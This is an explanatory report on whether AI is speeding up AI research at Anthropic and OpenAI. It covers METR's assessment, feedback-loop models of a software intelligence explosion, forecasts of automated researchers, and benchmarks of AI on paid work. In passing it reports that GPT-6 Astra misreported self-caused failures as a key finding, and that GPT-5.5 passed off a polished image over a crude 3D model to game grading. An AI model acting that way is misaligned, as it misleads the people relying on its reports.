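The increase from 4 to 12 does not show that labor uplift tripled. The questions, the methods and probably the respondents differed. Slack users can normally see their colleagues' reactions before adding their own, and enthusiastic users may be more likely to vote. A few very high answers can also raise an average substantially. If nine people answer 5 and one answers 75, the average is 12.

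People may also overestimate the time AI saves by counting tasks they wouldn't have done without it. If a researcher uses AI to make a chart in five minutes that would have taken an hour by hand, the speedup for that task is twelvefold. But if the researcher would never have made the chart without AI, the tool saved no time, and its value depends on how useful the chart was.

METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons. Anthropic used that survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

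METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research. Its more lasting objection was that Anthropic had focused its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before that.

### The argument from merged code

In July, METR looked for evidence that did not depend on how productive people felt. Anthropic's staff were merging about eight times as much code into the company's shared software as before. If each line was as useful as before, standard economic models imply a labor uplift from coding agents of more than 2.

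The uplift is less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. In one simple model, output equals the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The assumption about usefulness is the weak point. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. If it uses twice as many, the eightfold increase in lines is equivalent to a fourfold one, and the simple model gives an uplift of 2. Much of the new code may also be for minor tools that nobody would have written before, and perhaps only 5 to 20% as useful as ordinary code. Some researchers may enjoy working with AI so much that they write code that adds nothing to their research. Anthropic could check some of this with internal data, but outsiders can't.

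The code count makes a sizable labor uplift plausible but doesn't confirm a figure as high as 12. Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace also differ. The July analysis put it at about 3.5, while Cotra's rough estimate is 10, which happens to be close to the Slack poll results.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a recent update to its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra summarizes the version in force since July as two conditions:

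- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- This is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI in the public version of the August report but put it below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly be above 2. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

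METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

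Anthropic changed its public position within three months. In early November, while preparing to go public, it told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Such filings warn of possible developments, so the phrase is not a measurement. Cotra went further and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

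The remaining dispute is partly about which earlier period to use. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR used the average over 19 months. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, the threshold is 30, and METR's fitted pace of 29 falls short by one point a year, a difference too small for any capability index to settle. If Anthropic had once sustained 17 points a year, the threshold would be 34, and the same recent pace would be only 1.7 times as fast.

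The attribution condition is also open to interpretation. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old one. A strict reader could say that this falls short, though the doubling is still plausibly due to AI on a looser reading. The words "or expects" favor Cotra's conclusion, because Anthropic can meet the first condition before it has measured a doubling. On either reading, the threshold concerns Anthropic's pace, not how capable its models are.

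### An old speedup arriving late?

Some doubters accept that Anthropic sped up but dispute the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun that year and still in use, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared companies' records on the public ECI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models were introduced. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025.

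In nostalgebraist's view, each company has therefore sped up once, rather than the industry speeding up twice, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough. If a new training method could double one company's pace without much help from AI, it could do the same for another.

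The size of the effect is plausible, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others. The timing fits less well, because Epoch AI counts every model since February 2025 as a reasoning model, while METR dates Anthropic's speedup to October. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training well after first adopting it.

METR's account allows for such a cause in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why Anthropic's progress was still fast in October 2026. A sustained pace isn't by itself evidence that AI is responsible, because OpenAI's pace also stayed high after its speedup in 2024. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continued speed, so METR's public evidence can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

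The next few models should help distinguish these two explanations. If Anthropic has only caught up with an established method, its pace should level off at about twice the old rate. If AI is driving the acceleration, better models should speed up research further, and the pace should rise above that level unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has released more detail about how its staff use AI, but no outside team has investigated its pace as METR did at Anthropic. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

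OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or release a system.

On 18 November, OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It covers agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day.

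The commenter Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that these figures are evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and AI should therefore speed up research at both companies by similar amounts. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing.

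This is a serious objection to treating code as a measure of research. If computing power limits how many experiments OpenAI can run, faster coding will not let it run many more. AI could still help researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each one, which a count of experiments would not show. Progress in OpenAI's public models did speed up by a factor of about 1.4 between 2025 and early 2026. That is less than the main estimate for Anthropic but within the range of METR's alternative analyses.

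OpenAI's data also contain a possible sign of faster progress. On 24 November, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss had begun to fall faster around March 2026, and lower loss usually means a more capable model.

The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply those accumulated ideas and use computing power it could not exploit before.

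gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation that any case for AI-driven progress has to beat. On this account, most of the gain is a backlog that OpenAI can use only once, so its pretraining loss should soon stop falling so fast. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate through several more models, a backlog will become a less convincing explanation.

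## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Whether Anthropic's pace levels off or keeps rising depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the research behind the next AI. A more capable model does more of the researchers' work. That extra work, combined with computing power for experiments, produces more discoveries, which make the next model more capable. This feedback loop can weaken at any point. A model may help less than its benchmark scores suggest, researchers may run short of computing power, and discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones are gone.

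### The feedback loop in equations

Most models of the loop track effective compute:

E = C × A

Here E is effective compute, C is the computing power used to train a model, and A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, A doubles. Because E is the product of C and A, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each doubling of effective compute adds about the same amount to a model's ability, a progress multiplier of 2 means effective compute doubles twice as often as before.

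Researchers raise A by testing ideas. A common formula for their output, known to economists as the Cobb-Douglas function, is:

R = L^a × K^(1 − a)

R is research output per month, L is research labor including AI's help, and K is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, measures how important labor is. If a is 0.5, quadrupling labor alone doubles output, while quadrupling both inputs quadruples it.

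Diminishing returns enter through a third equation, which leaves out a constant that depends on the units:

growth rate of A = R ÷ A^b

The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the pace of improvement that a given research output can sustain falls by a factor of 2^b.

The last equation closes the loop by making labor depend on how good AI is:

L = H × A^c

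H is human labor, and A^c is the labor uplift when training compute stays constant. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the uplift by 2^c.

If human labor and all computing power stay constant, the four equations combine into one:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a × c − b)

When a × c is greater than b, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, even without additional computing power. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity or a software intelligence explosion. When a × c equals b, each doubling takes the same amount of time. When a × c is less than b, each doubling takes longer than the one before, although growth in staff or computing power can hide the slowdown.

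Suppose the first doubling takes three months. The time needed for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain in efficiency, depends heavily on the exponent:

| a × c − b | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 10 months |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 22 months |
| 0 | The same | 30 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 5 years |

A loop can therefore sustain itself and still take years to produce very large gains. A rise within months requires either that a × c exceed b by a wide margin or that AI already be close to the threshold.

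The exponents can also change over time. When models were too weak to help with research, c was close to zero. Lifland and colleagues infer that each ECI point has recently multiplied AI's contribution to research by more than it used to, so c has probably risen. The value of a may fall as labor becomes plentiful and experiments become the limit, and b may rise as algorithms approach the best possible efficiency. Either change could make an acceleration start strongly and then fade.

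### The labor uplift behind a doubled pace

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra worked backwards from that estimate to the labor uplift it requires.

Cotra's calculation starts by dividing AI progress between training compute and algorithms. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so better algorithms must account for the extra progress. If algorithms normally provide two-thirds of progress, doubling the overall pace requires ⅔x + ⅓ = 2, where x is the speedup in algorithmic progress, so x is 2.5. If they provide half, x is 3. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

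Next she assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important, so a is 0.5. Research output then rises with the square root of labor, so getting 2 to 3 times as much output requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

That range is only enough to start the faster pace. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the pace. Suppose research output previously had to grow by 50% a year to keep progress steady. Six months at 2.5 times the old pace would use up 15 months' worth of ideas, nine months more than usual. Output would then have to be 3.4 times what it would otherwise have been, instead of 2.5 times, and the necessary labor uplift would rise from about 6 to about 11. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift is about 10 after several months of fast progress,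 but she calls this very uncertain.

### What a fourfold uplift would yield

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had made a similar calculation in the other direction, after Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. He sets *a* at 0.55 and attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms. A fourfold labor uplift then makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a labor uplift of about 5.3 times.

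Anthropic drew a much more reassuring conclusion from the same survey. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes its estimate that the fourfold uplift gave a progress multiplier below 2 and that reaching 2 would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger". That is about 40-fold, compared with about 8-fold in the AI Futures Project's model, by Greenblatt's reading.

Most of this disagreement could come from a single exponent. Greenblatt considers values of a from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With his two-thirds share for algorithms, the results are:

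| Importance of labor (a) | Progress multiplier from a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's main estimate) | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 39 |

Anthropic's figure of about 40 corresponds to a value of roughly 0.25, which would make experiment compute three times as important as labor. Greenblatt was skeptical and asked Anthropic to publish its model or have outsiders review it. He also said Anthropic might have meant only that its informal survey could show 40 by the time progress doubled.

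Later figures do not settle the matter. By October the staff estimate of uplift had reached 12, which Greenblatt's equation converts to a progress multiplier of almost 3, well above METR's estimate of 2. The survey estimate may be too high, ideas may already have become harder to find, or *a* may be closer to 0.3 than to 0.55. All three explanations fit these estimates, but they have different consequences for the future.

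A fourth possibility is that Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to expand experiment compute in proportion. On this account, AI caused less than 50% of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

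In Greenblatt's equation, algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast if labor and experiment compute both rise 2.5-fold. The same rise in labor alone would make it 1.66 times as fast, which is 44% of the increase. When compute rises as much as labor, the labor uplift needed to double overall progress falls from 5.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so it is a possible explanation that has not been measured. If it is right, further acceleration depends on how long Anthropic can keep expanding its experiments.

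### The AI Futures Project's dates for an SAR

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into an AI-driven progress multiplier of 1.7. That is roughly what a doubled pace gives if AI accounts for 80% of it on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. It put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then forecast the arrival of an SAR, assuming no deliberate slowdown, in several ways:

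| Method | How it works | Forecast date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Extends employees' own estimates exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growth in AI's contribution per point | July or December 2027 |
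| Tom Davidson's toy model | Simulates the feedback loop, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations with a 1.7-fold AI-driven pace in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Filtered model with a second condition | Also requires a 1.2-fold pace in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. It assumes that the recent fast pace lasts but includes no further acceleration, so a date in 2027 does not require the feedback loop to keep strengthening. The uplift-per-point method gives December if the staff surveys are accurate, and July if AI provided almost no speedup a year earlier.

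For the automation method, Lifland and colleagues used a graph that Anthropic had published. The company has begun to report such figures regularly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures, the first of which is how much of the company's AI research is performed by AI. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of this work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger labor uplift must come from AI's help with work that people still lead, so the share of AI-led work is a poor guide to the current speedup.

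The seven results are not fully independent. Several rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's surveys, and the research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If the surveys are badly wrong or METR has misjudged the acceleration, several of the dates will shift together.

### How one extra data point moves the result

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI automates coding, then research taste, and then how automated research feeds back into further progress. Each simulation draws its parameters from ranges that reflect the forecasters' uncertainty. After filtering, the forecast uses only the simulations that match an observation.

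This observation was very unlikely under the model. In August, even the most aggressive forecaster's distribution, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven pace of 1.7 or more by November. The February 2027 date therefore comes from unusual simulations, where the model's assumptions have had little testing. In the median remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to accept given METR's tests, in which models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

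Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn their main conclusions.

The second condition shows how fragile the early date is. If AI already made progress 1.2 times as fast in May, its contribution grew more slowly on the way to 1.7 than it did in most simulations that matched November alone, and the forecast moves later. A simple extrapolation, separate from the AI Futures Model, gives a sense of the effect. Suppose the part of the pace that comes from AI, meaning the multiplier minus 1, grows exponentially from May to November and continues at the same rate:

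| AI-driven pace in May | AI-driven pace in November | Doubling time of AI's contribution | Pace reaches 5 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.9 months | November 2027 |

A difference of 0.2 in the May figure moves the date by seven months, and nobody measured the May figure that accurately. In the spring, Greenblatt guessed that the labor uplift was about 1.55, which gives a pace of about 1.2 in his equation. The fourfold uplift from the staff survey gives about 1.75. If the survey and the November figure of 1.7 are both right, AI's contribution did not grow in between.

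Mowshowitz makes the same general point, that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can shift dates dramatically. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does. Unless there is a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in around a year, but only if the feedback loop is strong enough for a software-only singularity. Davidson is less sure than the AI Futures Project seems to be that the loop is that strong. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses how METR's findings should change estimates of each step in the loop. The steps correspond to the exponents c, a and b.

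Davidson revised the first step, from a more capable model to more research labor, the most. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index in the period METR studied. He would have expected much less extra labor from a gain of that size, so c is probably higher than he had thought.

He only slightly revised the second step, in which more labor leads to more research output. Progress roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labor barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It is still compatible with a limit on progress at several times today's pace.

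The evidence for the third step, from research output to better models, is indirect. METR thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If progress became easier, b is lower than people believed. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration must therefore give more weight to easier progress, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew unusually fast, as in Tadepalli's objection.

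Davidson concludes that self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely but "could still go either way". He also expects automated AI research to greatly speed up progress even if the feedback loop then weakens, because a one-off gain in labor would still raise the pace.

METR staff had worked on this question before the Anthropic investigation. In February, METR's *Notes* (2026) published Thomas Kwa's description of a model with only eight parameters. The model is based on the AI Futures Model and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could sustain itself.

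Kwa's forecast is about five years later than the November dates, but the two are hard to compare directly because he made his nine months before METR estimated a doubled pace, and he used a different endpoint. If people still do 1% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most 100 times as fast, whereas an SAR can replace the whole research staff. A company whose systems do 99% of the tasks could also still prefer to keep its best researchers for the remaining 1%.

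### Experiment compute and other brakes

The most important objection is that research needs experiments, and AI cannot think its way to the result of a large training run. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, more labor always helps, even if computing power never grows. Other formulas impose a ceiling. The usual one is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

R = (a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r)^(1/r)

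When r is negative, labor can't fully replace experiments. If labor and experiments are equally important today, and experiment compute stays constant, an increase in labor has these effects on research output:

| Labor uplift | Output with Cobb-Douglas | Output with a moderate bottleneck (r = −0.5) | Output with a severe bottleneck (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
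| 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 4 | 2 |

The three formulas give nearly the same output at a fourfold uplift, where they differ by far less than the uncertainty in the surveys, but very different outputs at a hundredfold uplift. Current data from Anthropic therefore can't establish whether the loop will run into a ceiling. Greenblatt expects something close to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about 30-fold, but acknowledges that larger increases may behave very differently.

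The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has barely changed, which hints at such a ceiling. The usual reply is that better researchers get more out of each experiment because they drop weak ideas earlier, run smaller tests first and find errors before an expensive run begins. This is why research taste is central to the AI Futures Model.

That reply may fail for what Davidson calls scale-dependent algorithms, which emerge only at new, larger scales of computing power. If much of past progress came from such algorithms, small experiments can't find the next ones, and a company with constant training compute would soon run out of improvements. Davidson counts METR's failure to find a significant bottleneck as slight evidence against this, though METR was not confident.

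Training also takes time, and a company usually has to train a new model to benefit from a better algorithm. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to the AI Futures Model in August, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. If a full training run takes three months, the loop can complete only four rounds a year through new models, however quickly researchers work. Companies can shorten the delay by training existing models further, but this may capture only part of the gain.

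People who expect a rapid rise have long known about most of these obstacles. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* lists limited experiment compute, dependence on human work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and judges that none is enough to slow progress decisively. A commenter on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, defends the related argument behind *AI 2027*. Suppose AI can fully automate research engineering, and human researchers without AI would need about five years to automate the rest of AI research. If automated engineers make progress five times as fast, that work would take one year. The argument is sound if the multiplier applies to all the remaining work, but faster engineering may not help with the slowest part.

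Naam objects to the first step of the loop, in which higher benchmark scores translate into more useful labor. He calculates that, for the same models, 80% time horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizon on OpenAI's own work also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. If this is typical, a steep rise in a benchmark index may bring only a modest rise in research labor. METR's estimate of AI's contribution partly avoids this problem because it also drew on interviews and internal records, but it still measured the pace of progress by benchmarks.

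### From automated AI research to everything else

An SAR could be poor at negotiating a contract or diagnosing a patient. The forecasts of a TED-AI before 2028 therefore assume a second step, in which automated researchers quickly extend AI's abilities to almost all other cognitive work.

Mowshowitz expects this step to be short because a company would use its SAR to build better AI. The most promising route is to improve how models learn. An SAR that found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples would improve their performance in law, medicine and management at once. It could also write training exercises for each field, a task that now takes many specialists. The test for a TED-AI also allows three months of preparation, so a system that learns quickly need not know every job beforehand.

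AI's abilities in other fields may also lag because companies put most of their effort into AI research, not because those abilities are harder to develop. A company could then close the gap quickly by turning its automated researchers to those fields.

AI research is unusually well suited to AI. Much of it is done on computers, many experiments give a numerical result within hours or days, and the company doing the research owns the data it needs. In some other fields, results take much longer, and automated researchers can't shorten the wait by thinking faster. A manager may learn only after a year whether a reorganization worked, and a doctor may wait longer to see whether a treatment helped.

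Training is also harder where a program cannot check the results, as in legal strategy. But an SAR would need good research taste, which is also hard to check. Building an SAR would show that developers can train at least one kind of judgment to the top human level, though they might succeed only because AI research gives frequent feedback.

Training data is scarcest where work is private or undocumented. Skilled professionals often rely on conversations, habits and knowledge of particular people that nobody writes down. Better algorithms could reduce the amount of data a model needs, and companies could collect more data by deploying AI in many workplaces at once. But customers would have to grant access and cooperate, and an AI research system can't make that happen by itself.

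Even a small part that cannot be sped up can dominate the total time. Suppose a TED-AI is three years of progress at the old pace away when an SAR arrives:

| Part of the remaining work that cannot go faster | Time if the rest goes 5 times as fast | Time if the rest goes 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 4 months |
| One-tenth | 10 months | 7 months |
| One-third | 17 months | 14 months |

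In the last row, even infinitely fast research would take a year, unless the company could start the slow part earlier or do it alongside the rest. *Situational Awareness* expects dramatic leaps in other sciences to take years rather than months. Many of those leaps depend on physical experiments, which AI need not carry out to have near-universal task ability. But the forecast shows that, even on an optimistic view, AI could master other fields long after it automates AI research.

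### Which inputs matter most

The simplest model from the AI Futures Project makes the effect of each input easy to see. It forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is an easier milestone than an SAR. The model assumes that the coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

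Here u is the present coding uplift and U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for the doubling time. The uplift above 1 must therefore grow 19-fold, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives very different dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's August estimates | Forecast date for an Automated Coder |
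|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 2 months, as the staff surveys imply | May 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | May 2030 |
| Threshold of 32 | September 2028 |

All of these inputs have some support. The survey estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being above trend. The present uplift of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR study of developers. METR thinks the study's results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk working without it. The threshold is 32 in the median case of the full AI Futures Model, but Kokotajlo lowered it because AI can do all of the coding even if it is less efficient than people.

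The threshold matters least here. The doubling time and the present uplift matter most, but neither has a good public measurement. Staff estimates come from informal polls, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Greenblatt said that if he became convinced of the survey's fourfold uplift, his median for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years, mainly because it would mean AI was already further along than he had thought.

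Forecasts based on METR's time horizon are just as sensitive. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. These changes and data on new models moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the AI Futures Model to forecast an SAR in about February 2027 if the doubling time is one month and about August 2027 if it is two.

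After full automation, the outcome depends mainly on diminishing returns and on how well labor can substitute for experiments. Researchers can estimate both from past progress, but labor and computing power grew together for years, so their effects are hard to separate. A company could learn more by giving similar teams different amounts of compute for experiments and comparing their results. No one has measured how quickly an SAR would lead to a TED-AI, because no SAR exists yet.

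## Performance on real work and open problems

AI can speed up its own development only if higher benchmark scores translate into more useful work, and it can do nearly every task only if this holds in almost every field. Several groups have tested this link by giving AI systems jobs that people are paid to do and judging the results as an employer or client would.

### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to hand over some of its work to AI. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch AI scored the results against the requirements it sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch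 AI could leave the task to the model.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Epoch AI would still have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the tested models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

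The same model had nearly perfect scores on several hard benchmarks, including 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

On 17 November, Hong published results for six models, including the newest. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. When analyzing a data center, two Claude models did reach the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to improve a draft by reviewing it.

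If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points between versions, while OpenAI's gained none. Yet both companies' models had risen by several points on the ECI. A higher ECI score therefore doesn't guarantee better performance on a given kind of work.

The count of zero automated tasks slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the set. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI masters it, the remaining set will always show little or no automation. The average score is a better guide to progress. In February, when Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

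### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, animation and audio. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they total more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. Human judges compare the AI's result with the one a paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

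The best result has risen about sixfold since the benchmark came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| AI system | Share of projects automated | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

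In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) dates the launch to October 2025 and the latest result, 16.1% for Fable 5, to July 2026. Chance can't explain the rise. If the projects are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 1 to 5% for the first result and 12 to 21% for the latest.

Some of the rise came from a better setup. The three newest models in the table could operate a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticized each result until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. However, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of setup. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more to run, so most of the difference in scores probably comes from the model.

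The projects also show why automatic grading can mislead. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. When tested on two newer models, the judge estimated that GPT-5.5 had automated 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 18.8%, two to three times the rates that human judges found. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so automatic grading can show which model is better even when it greatly exaggerates how much work the models can do.

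Contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizon, AI was no less likely to succeed at freelance projects that had taken people longer. It took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled professional. A longer time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how many freelance projects AI can complete.

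AI systems scored far higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which uses a similar standard. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations. Professionals also graded the results, without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the tasks, roughly triple the rate of the previous generation of models. In the same year, the best AI system automated 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks measure whether AI's work is as good as a professional's, so much of the gap must come from the choice of tasks and how they are presented.

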